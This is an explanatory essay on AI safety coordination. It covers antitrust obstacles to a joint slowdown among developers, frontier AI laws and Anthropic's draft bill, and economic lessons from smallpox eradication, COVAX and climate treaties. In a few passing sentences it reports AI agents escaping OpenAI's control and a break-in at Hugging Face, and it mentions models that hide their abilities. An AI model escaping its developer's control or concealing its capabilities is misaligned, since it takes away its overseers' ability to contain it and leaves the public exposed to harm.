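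On 30 November, in a second essay, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January 2027. Anthropic is also testing a rule that, for 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training, the company can't use it in research to make the next generation more capable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei sees the rule as a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Both measures bind only Anthropic, and its rivals can take advantage of them.

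### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their effects. They judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

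An agreement to restrict output usually falls in the first group. If oil companies agree to pump less, the price rises and customers lose. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement in the same way, because the developers would be limiting the quality of what they sell or how fast they improve it. An agreement framed as a promise to slow down together looks much worse than one framed as a joint programme of safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

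An example shows why judges are suspicious of agreements among competitors. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to avoid losing customers to one another. If they agree to produce one a year instead, each saves $10 billion a year, and none loses customers to the others, because none has moved ahead. They save this money whether or not they use the extra months for safety tests.

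The companies could reply that the slowdown protects the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, and argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The case for a pacing agreement is that competition makes AI development dangerous, which is close to the argument the Court rejected.

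Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through the 12 September public exchange, and that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' July statement as evidence that the companies began coordinating earlier.

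The plaintiffs will have to prove that there was an agreement. Companies can legally make the same decision as their rivals as long as each makes it independently, and it is not obvious that a chief executive who praises an essay has promised to delay anything. But an agreement can be illegal even if it is unwritten or public. The commitment to admit evaluators is the clearest promise in the exchange, but it does not limit any company's output.

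On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that a judge had refused SpaceXAI's request to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case, so the company has to defend itself alongside the other three. The ruling did not decide whether any agreement existed or whether it would be illegal. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can normally collect three times their losses.

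### Exemptions and guidance

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research ventures some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge these ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of their venture risk paying only the actual losses instead of three times as much. Developers could use the Act to build safety tests together, but it generally does not protect an agreement that restricts its members' other research, as a pacing agreement would.

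Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start providing assurance about its safety. Some senators had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, though the report's title suggests that they did not manage to keep it in the bill.

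The officials who enforce antitrust law were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, and Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, also saw no need for an exemption, according to quotations in Mondaq, which publishes commentary by law firms.

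Woodward pointed to the two agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. In it, the agencies told companies that they could generally share technical information about attacks, such as malware signatures, because this has little to do with prices or business plans. A similar statement could cover flaws in AI models, incident reports and ways of testing for dangerous abilities. It would be much harder to extend it to release dates or the amount of computing power each company uses.

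Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Guidance is quicker to write than a statute and easier to withdraw, but it covers only what the agencies themselves will do. Subscribers can still sue, although judges may find the guidance persuasive.

### Safety coordination or cartel

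People who want developers to be free to coordinate can argue that antitrust law wrongly focuses on protecting customers, because a careless release mostly endangers other people. If a model is a few months late, customers lose only a somewhat better chatbot. A court that considers only the effect on competition may therefore forbid an agreement that would leave nearly everyone better off, including most customers.

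INPO gives this argument some support, since its members shared information and pressured one another for years. But it improved how they ran their plants without asking them to generate less electricity. Similarly, a developer can adopt a rival's safety test and still release its model on time.

Opponents point out that a slowdown can be profitable. Developers who wrote the terms themselves could choose limits that favor the leading companies, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a delay was needed for safety or just suited the companies. One of the Chamber's experts notes that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) are harsher in their *Washington Monthly* article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

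The plaintiffs in California object to a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability," according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

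Kanter likewise said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to provide safe products. This is convincing for the many precautions that work even if nobody else takes them, such as securing a test environment so that agents cannot escape, but less convincing for limiting the pace of development, since a company that holds back may only let a competitor take the lead.

The terms of an agreement would suggest its purpose. If developers agree to release no more than one model a year, they will profit from the delay even if their models are safe. A checkpoint that applies only to models with a particular dangerous ability, and ends when an outside body confirms that the safeguards work, gives them less opportunity for abuse. But judges would still have to decide whether the ability was dangerous and the safeguards were good enough, and one of the Chamber's experts thought such questions were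 beyond the competence of even the antitrust agencies. A legislature is better placed to decide them.

### What a law can do that an agreement cannot

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* criticises Amodei's plan but quotes his reason for preferring regulation, that it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In the example of five developers with a costly safeguard, each gained 6 by skipping it, whatever the others did. If the fine for skipping it were more than 6, each company would do better to adopt the safeguard, even if it didn't trust the others to do the same.

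A law also avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys it has not made an agreement with its rivals. Developers could still face antitrust risk if they met privately to decide how to comply.

The European Union and several American states have passed laws on frontier AI. Congress had not passed one by mid-October 2026, when CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* described a draft that Anthropic had been showing to members. The table compares the draft with the European and New York laws.

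| | Main duties | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
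| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Test frontier models, disclose the findings, let independent evaluators assess the company and its models | A federal judge can suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of very large harm |

Illinois's SB 315 takes the same general approach as the New York law. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counts both among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass. These laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents, but not to get official approval before releasing a model. Amodei explains that Anthropic preferred transparency while the risks were unclear, because rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. By June he thought it was time for binding tests like those for aircraft, with a power to block models that failed.

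A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million under the European law. A first fine of $1 million in New York would be trivial for that company, and if breaking a rule let it release a profitable model a month early, it might think the fine worth paying. Requiring companies to publish safety plans could still have an effect, because journalists can report when a company breaks its promises, and people it has injured may be able to use the plan as evidence in court.

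Anthropic's draft would give the federal government more power than the New York law gives the state. The government could block a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to act. OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July, but the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met the draft's threshold for damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

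None of these rules directly limits how fast capabilities grow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including one that would. After a large jump in capability, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the authorities could extend the wait.

Suppose a developer produces a new generation of models every 180 days. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, with no progress on the next generation in the meantime, would lengthen the cycle to between 240 and 270 days and slow progress by 25% to 33%. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing would slow it by about 7%. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could continue working with older models.

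The other principles cover risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Developers would have to assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. The earlier assessments matter because most of the agents in the July break-in ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed every regulation, which would preserve some incentive to do more than the legal minimum.

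### Who writes the rules

Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but it has also drafted a bill and campaigned for others. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his argument to pacing AI development. A large company can hire lawyers and safety staff to deal with complicated rules, but a new competitor may not be able to afford to.

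Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies. The RAISE Act's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most newcomers are exempt. But a revenue threshold could also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The EU instead mainly uses the amount of computing power used in training, which is more closely tied to the danger but still an imperfect measure of it.

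The choice of inspectors can also favour the incumbents. The American Conservative objects that METR, the organisation Amodei named as a possible evaluator, has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Even so, an evaluator that hopes to keep such a large client has reason to be lenient. A government could avoid that by choosing the evaluators itself and billing the developers.

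One clause in the draft shows why it matters who writes a bill. It would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to suspend a model, and would bar the rest of the federal government from suspending one. There are good arguments for the clause, since it would protect developers from arbitrary or political decisions. Anthropic also has a direct interest in it, because in June the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

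The draft would override some state laws, including California's. Amodei wrote in the November essay that a federal law should set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The essay's position is better for safety if Congress passes a weak law, because states could make up for its weakness. Developers would have to follow several sets of rules, but the companies concerned can afford to.

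A company's self-interest does not make its proposals wrong. Rules that Anthropic can easily meet might still restrain a careless rival. Legislators can also ask the company's engineers what is technically possible without letting the company set the thresholds and penalties.

### Where a country's law stops

The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, which gives it some influence over American and Chinese developers. American states have similar influence over companies that do business in them. The Act has much less influence over a model that a company keeps inside its own laboratories in another country, and a developer can choose not to sell in Europe. A court order against a foreign developer also cannot recall model weights that the developer has already published.

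Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions without losing its lead. He also wants to widen that lead through chip export controls, and Chinese state media took the whole proposal as an attempt to hold China back. *China Daily* compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A federal law could make every American developer slow down at once, but no legislature has authority over both those developers and their Chinese competitors.

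## Paying for protection that everyone shares

No legislature had authority over every country in the 1960s either, yet governments on both sides of the Cold War worked together to eradicate smallpox. They have done much worse at limiting greenhouse gases. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods, which benefit every country, by whose effort decides the result. Whose effort matters differs from one danger to another, and this largely determines who has to cooperate.

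### Whose effort counts

Barrett built on Jack Hirshleifer's article *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), which imagines a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall in front of his own land. Suppose four owners build walls 3 metres high and a fifth builds one of 1 metre. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so all five have only 1 metre of protection. The other four gain nothing from their extra 2 metres, so they would benefit from helping the fifth build higher. If the owners were firing at a single incoming missile, one good shot would save everyone. If they were bailing out floodwater, only the total number of buckets would matter, and each owner would be tempted to leave some of the work to the others.

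Barrett distinguishes five types. The table simplifies his own, which AI Impacts (2016), a research group, reprinted in a post about advanced AI.

| Type | What the result depends on | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The strongest effort by one country or group | Deflecting an asteroid | Not usually |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Eradicating a disease | Yes, unless countries need only be sure that the others will act |
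| Aggregate effort | The total of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not testing nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers | No, once enough countries take part |

Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, points out that Monaco could ignore climate change without making a noticeable difference. But a smallpox outbreak in Monaco could prevent eradication as surely as one in China.

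*Cross-Cutting Issues* (Barrett, Jacquet and colleagues, 2006) gives a simple condition for funding all-or-nothing projects. If the country that gains most would benefit by more than the project's total cost, it has reason to pay for the whole project itself. Deflecting an asteroid large enough to end human life would easily meet this condition. So did developing the polio vaccines, which an American charity funded to protect Americans and which the whole world now uses. If no single country's benefit exceeds the cost but their combined benefit does, countries have to share the cost, as European governments do for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

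Protection that would mostly benefit poor people may get no funding at all. In 2000, only 10% of global research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. Anomaly adds that even a country with enough reason to pay alone would prefer that another country pay.

### Smallpox and the last countries

The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, and the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), approved it the next year, but very little happened at first. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, vaccinating everyone at risk would have cost an estimated $98 million, but the campaign spent about $0.5 million a year in the early 1960s. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson wanted a project to mark International Cooperation Year, and the United States promised more support.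 CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* says the two superpowers also wanted to stop imported cases and each hoped to show its strengths to the world.

An intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967, when the disease was still killing between 1.5 and 2 million people a year. At first it relied on mass vaccination. Later, teams searched villages and markets for cases, isolated the sick and vaccinated the people around them. By September 1973 only Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia still had the disease.

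The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $298 million, of which foreign donors paid $98 million and the affected countries $200 million. The usual estimate of the benefit is $1.35 billion a year, about $1 billion of it in poor countries. At a discount rate of 3%, that is worth $45 billion. Barrett and colleagues divide this by the donors' $98 million to get a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1. Including the affected countries' spending lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that Donald Henderson, who led the campaign, argued that most of those countries spent little more than they were already spending to control the disease, so the higher ratio may better reflect the extra cost.

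The estimate of the benefit is rough, because much of it comes from scaling up India's lost economic output. But rich countries alone saved about $350 million a year, mainly on vaccination. At the same discount rate, those savings would be worth nearly $12 billion, or 39 times the full cost of the campaign.

Barrett calculates in *Eradication versus control* (2004) that the United States could have paid all the foreign donations to smallpox eradication itself and still gained about 50 times what it spent. It contributed much less than the full amount. The World Health Assembly voted to charge member states for about a third of the foreign money. The rest was voluntary, and donors gave so little that Sweden and a few others had to fill the gap near the end. Barrett concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007) that the campaign nearly failed even though theory predicted no serious free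 riding.

The last countries with smallpox mattered because the disease could spread again from any of them. Bangladesh had been free of it until refugees brought it back during the civil war that led to independence. Refugees later carried it from Ethiopia into Somalia, where health workers traced the last naturally occurring outbreak in October 1977. Until then, every other country had reason to keep vaccinating.

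India had a strong incentive to eliminate smallpox, which cost its economy around $700 million a year, while eliminating it took only about $17 million of extra spending. But India had tried alone and failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skill. Everyone's protection depended on the weakest country, so helping India was in the donors' own interest. That help also required a government that outsiders could work with. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* notes that Somalia's government fell in 1991, and doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox under today's conditions.

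### Why COVAX fell short

In 2020 the WHO and two international vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries together. A country that joined would share in a range of vaccines, so it could still get others if the one it favoured failed in trials. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but did not deliver its first billion until January 2022.

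Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often before COVAX had enough money to compete. COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, whose exports the Indian government restricted in spring 2021 as infections surged at home. COVAX's first international delivery reached Ghana in February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating.

The incentives differed from those for smallpox. While vaccines were scarce, Britain could not use a dose that went to Ghana, so the vaccine was not a public good. A rich country could protect most of its people without waiting for anyone else, and nobody expected to eradicate the virus and stop vaccinating. Barrett had described this problem for measles in 2004. A rich country that has eliminated a disease at home gains little by paying to control it elsewhere, so its contribution is essentially aid. Rich countries did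 have some interest in preventing new variants, but not enough to share doses while their own citizens were queuing.

COVAX still delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, and Gavi credited it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Much of that protection came later than planned. To buy doses when rich countries did, COVAX would have needed its money before the pandemic began.

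### Taxes and promises to buy

A state can raise money for a public good by taxing people who would otherwise leave others to pay for it. In the five-developer example, a tax of 10 on each developer would pay for all five safeguards and leave each developer 10 better off, and none could opt out. The state could also tax the people outside the industry whom the safeguards protect, and so pay for precautions that even the five developers together would not find worth buying.

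The United Nations has no such power. Its members must contribute to its budget, as WHO members had to contribute to the smallpox campaign, but countries can leave either organisation. Money for global public goods therefore usually comes from taxes raised by national governments, and each government hopes another will pay more.

Offering money for a new vaccine can also fail to produce one if the manufacturer doubts it will be paid. Once a company has spent $500 million on development, it can't undo that spending, so a buyer can offer a price that barely covers manufacturing. A company that expects this won't start development. Barrett and colleagues identify such doubts as a major obstacle to vaccines for poor countries.

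An advance purchase commitment deals with the problem by fixing the payment before the company invests. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers that joined had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return they received about twice that price for roughly the first fifth of the doses.

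In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that companies had developed three pneumococcal vaccines under the scheme and that more than 150 million children had been immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because the two vaccines differed in other ways. The first two pneumococcal vaccines were also nearly finished when the donors made their pledge, so the scheme is better evidence that a guaranteed market gets factories built than that it gets new vaccines invented.

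### Pledges that depend on other people's pledges

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only if enough people make it. The all-or-nothing contract among the five developers is one example. A developer acting alone would lose 6, but under the contract a developer chooses between a payoff of 0 and a payoff of 10.

This removes the fear of acting alone, but a developer that expects someone else to refuse still has no particular reason to sign, because it gets 0 either way. If all five expect this, none may sign. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested having a sponsor promise signers a small bonus if the pledge fails. The table shows one developer's result with a bonus of 1, assuming that the others do not go ahead without it.

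| The developer's choice | The other four all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, with no bonus | 10 | 0 |
| Sign, with a bonus of 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, signing is better whatever the others do, so all five sign and the sponsor pays nothing. The sponsor must still have 4 available, or nobody will believe the offer.

The bonus does not help when a developer is better off without the pledge. Suppose one developer expects to win the race and values the completed pledge at −3. If the other four have signed, its signature would complete the pledge, so it compares −3 with 0 and refuses. The sponsor then pays the four who signed, and nobody builds a safeguard. A larger bonus would not change the developer's decision, because the bonus is due only if the pledge fails. A developer that would gain from the pledge might also refuse as a bargaining tactic,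 since the other four stand to gain 40 between them and could pay for its signature.

Letting the pledge take effect with fewer signatures makes it harder for hold-outs to block it, but brings back free riding. If three signatures are enough, each signer gains 2 and each outsider gains 12, so every developer would rather three others signed. Suppose they can't agree who will sign, and each signs with the same probability. In the game's equilibrium, where signing and refusing give the same average payoff, that probability is 31%, and the pledge succeeds only 18% of the time. A bonus of 1 raises the probability of signing to 41% and the chance of success to 34%, so most attempts still fail.

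Experiments on crowdfunding are more encouraging. Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021) that bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more. But their participants contributed small sums to a shared project, while a developer that signed a pledge about its main product might have billions of dollars at stake and a strong view about whether its rivals would keep their word.

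### Which type of public good is AI safety?

AI Impacts classed the technical problem of making a very powerful AI safe as a "single best effort" problem, because everyone could use a solution once somebody found it. It expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the problem as long as they were not racing one another, but it assumed that governments would lead AI development. Companies lead it now, and a company has less reason than a country to pay for safety research because the company receives only a small part of the benefit of keeping a population alive.

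The research's usefulness may also depend on whether the least careful developers apply it. If one developer discovers how to detect a model that hides its abilities, careless developers still have to run the test. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published in July, observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Inventing better methods would not have prevented the incidents in which developers ignored the methods they already had.

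The Consensus followed a meeting in Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The Consensus argues that rivals can share some research with little harm to their competitive positions, as Boeing and Airbus do with information about aviation safety. Its examples include tests for dangerous abilities, standards for managing risk, thresholds for unacceptable danger and some methods of verification. It excludes research that involves sensitive intellectual property.

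The boundary is harder to draw for research that also improves a product. Bengio and colleagues say that unreliability is holding back sales of AI agents, so a developer has good reason to invest in making its agents reliable and equally good reason to keep the method secret. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has little commercial value, so rivals should be more willing to share it but less willing to pay for it. That makes it a better candidate for public money.

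Guarding against misuse combines several types of shared protection. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Preventing a dangerous ability from spreading through published weights depends on the weakest link, because one developer that releases a capable model without durable safeguards makes the ability available to everyone. Screening by companies that make DNA to order also depends on the weakest link, because a customer whom most companies would turn away can look for one that does not check.

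Once a model is widely available, protection depends more on the combined efforts of many people. Each hospital or power company that repairs a software flaw leaves attackers one fewer target, although the others remain exposed. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) gives controlling computer viruses as an intermediate case, in which the least careful users matter most but other people's efforts still count. Bengio and colleagues added this kind of resilience to their agenda because misuse was growing, making it a fourth main area alongside risk assessment, safer development and control. Governments can fund much of it at home without waiting for an international agreement, because a country that secures its own hospitals gets most of the benefit.

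A pacing agreement is a case of mutual restraint. Money may pay for inspectors, but no single country or company can supply the restraint on everyone's behalf. People also disagree about whether restraint is a public good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating a worldwide ban on cloning for medical research as one. He argues that it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion on such research, and that the idea of a public good works best for things that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Developers who believe that slower AI progress would delay new medicines could likewise deny that a pacing agreement benefits everyone. That objection is much weaker against a better test for dangerous abilities, which even those developers could use.

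### What protection from AI risk might be worth

The economist Charles Jones asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) what people would pay for such protection if they cared only about themselves. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of the population. Many experts put the risk of catastrophe from AI at least that high.

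Economists infer what people will pay for safety from choices such as how much extra they demand to do a dangerous job. In the United States, these choices value preventing one death at around $10 million. A person facing a 1% risk of death would therefore pay about $100,000 to remove it, which is more than a year's output per person (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, that is nearly 6% of output a year. Jones then builds a fuller model in which extra spending brings diminishing returns. He finds that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if people place no value on future generations.

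The result depends heavily on whether the spending would reduce the risk. By a simple calculation, spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,600 a person. At $10 million a life, that is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of death by at least 0.086 percentage points. If the danger is much smaller than experts fear, or if nobody knows how to reduce it, the best amount to spend in Jones's model can be zero. No one has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The $10 million figure comes from small risks to individuals, and people may think differently about a risk to everyone at once. In the pandemic, by contrast, people were responding to deaths they could see.

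Public spending began at a tiny fraction of Jones's minimum of one per cent of output. In 2024, one per cent of American output was about $290 billion, and Congress allowed up to $10 million for the government's new AI Safety Institute. Britain initially invested £100 million in the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, less than half of one per cent of one year of Jones's minimum for Britain. Neither sum includes research grants or company spending, but adding those would still leave spending in either country far below Jones's minimum.

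A single rich country could justify spending far more without waiting for anyone else. If the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $10 million each, a $10 billion American research programme would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by three in a million. For research of this kind, the benefit to the country that pays (B₁) is almost certainly greater than the cost (C). The benefit to the United States also exceeded the cost of its contribution to smallpox eradication, yet that contribution arrived late and was less than the campaign needed.

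## Treaties that states have reason to keep

One rich country can pay for a vaccine or a safety test that the whole world uses, but it cannot cut other countries' emissions or hold back a technology that they keep developing. That takes an agreement. Nobody can force a state to sign one, and a state that has signed can usually leave after giving notice. A treaty therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member gains more by keeping it than by breaking or leaving it.

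### Why the treaty stops at three

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett asked how much a self-enforcing treaty can achieve. He counts a treaty as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In his model, members choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

The five developers can become five states. Each safeguard still costs 10 and is worth 4 to every state.

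| Members | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 50 |

As in the developers' bargaining, states would build nothing if only two joined the treaty but would go ahead if three did, and a fourth would do better to stay out. None of the three would leave, because the other two would then stop and the one that left would get 0 instead of 2. The stable treaty therefore has three members.

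With a hundred such states, a stable treaty still has three members, because two would gain too little to act and a fourth would do better outside. The three members and 97 outsiders gain 1,170 in total. If all hundred took part, each would gain 390, for a total of 39,000. The stable treaty thus secures 60% of the possible gain among five states but only 3% among a hundred.

A large treaty can be stable when there is little to gain. Suppose that each safeguard costs the state that adopts it 10 and is worth only 0.12 to each of the hundred states. A treaty then needs 84 members for their combined benefit from a safeguard to exceed its cost, and if any of the 84 leaves, the treaty ends. Yet if all hundred states joined, each would gain only 2. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has achieved much.

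States can usually choose how much to do, not just whether to act. An FAO chapter on environmental treaties uses a version of Barrett's model in which ten states decide how far to cut pollution. Each unit cut is worth 10 to every state, and cutting q units costs a state q²/8. Acting alone, each state cuts 40 units. In a treaty, each member cuts 40 units for every member the treaty has, so when a state joins, each existing member cuts 40 more units in return.

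That is enough to attract three states. Each member cuts 120 units and ends up with 4,600, compared with 3,800 if there were no treaty, while each outsider gets 6,200. A fourth member would get only 5,600, so no other state joins. The treaty raises the total for all ten states from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

The model does not determine which three states join, and each state would rather be an outsider. Real countries differ, so those with the most to gain are the most likely to join. The model also assumes that every extra unit of protection is worth the same, which would be wrong if everyone knew the exact point at which disaster begins.

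### A penalty on outsiders

Suppose four of the five states have joined a treaty that requires every member to build a safeguard. A penalty of more than 6 on outsiders makes joining the better choice for the fifth state, just as a fine of that size would make building a safeguard the better choice for a developer. Once all five have joined, each member faces the same choice as the fifth state did, so none would leave.

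The penalty might be a trade ban under which an outsider loses 2.5 for each member that applies it. Three members can then impose a loss of 7.5, which is enough to bring in the fourth and fifth states, but two members can impose only 5, which is too little to bring in a third. The treaty can avoid this problem by taking effect only when three states have joined. Each of those three knows that if it withdrew, the treaty would lapse and its gain would fall from 2 to 0.

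In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett points out that such a penalty makes joining a treaty much like an assurance game, even though the underlying problem is still a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty large enough to keep a state in the treaty is also large enough to make it comply, because the worst a member can credibly do is behave like an outsider.

A trade ban usually hurts the countries that impose it too, and the more severe it is, the less believable the threat becomes. Trade disputes avoid much of this difficulty. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled them illegal. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, recounts how the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election in which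 Florida could matter. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The EU could direct its response at a single country, whereas a country that stops cutting its emissions to punish one free rider harms everybody.

### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Governments have tried three treaty designs to protect the atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol bans chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement deal with greenhouse gases.

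| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Every member, with later deadlines for poorer ones | Industrial countries only | Every member, under a pledge it writes itself |
| Who took part | Every country | Most countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada left | Nearly every country, but the United States has left twice |
| Penalty | No trade with outsiders in the banned chemicals | A larger cut in the next period, which nobody could enforce | None for missing a pledge |
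| Result | Use of the chemicals down by about 98% | Remaining members met their targets while world emissions rose | Lower forecasts of warming, but emissions still at record levels in 2024 |

The Montreal Protocol forbids its members to trade the banned chemicals, or products that contain them, with countries outside the treaty. Other governments believed this threat because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without the ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold the same chemicals from there, which economists call leakage. Members have never had to impose the ban on a country that stayed out. When Russia threatened not to comply, they signalled that they might restrict its trade, and according to Barrett that was enough. An AI treaty would need something comparable to withhold from outsiders, perhaps advanced chips.

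A fund also helped poorer countries with their costs, and rich members had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. Barrett argues that such payments do little by themselves, because somebody still has to make the rich countries pay. But the payments made the threat of trade restrictions fairer, since poor countries no longer had to choose between losing trade and paying for a problem they had done little to cause.

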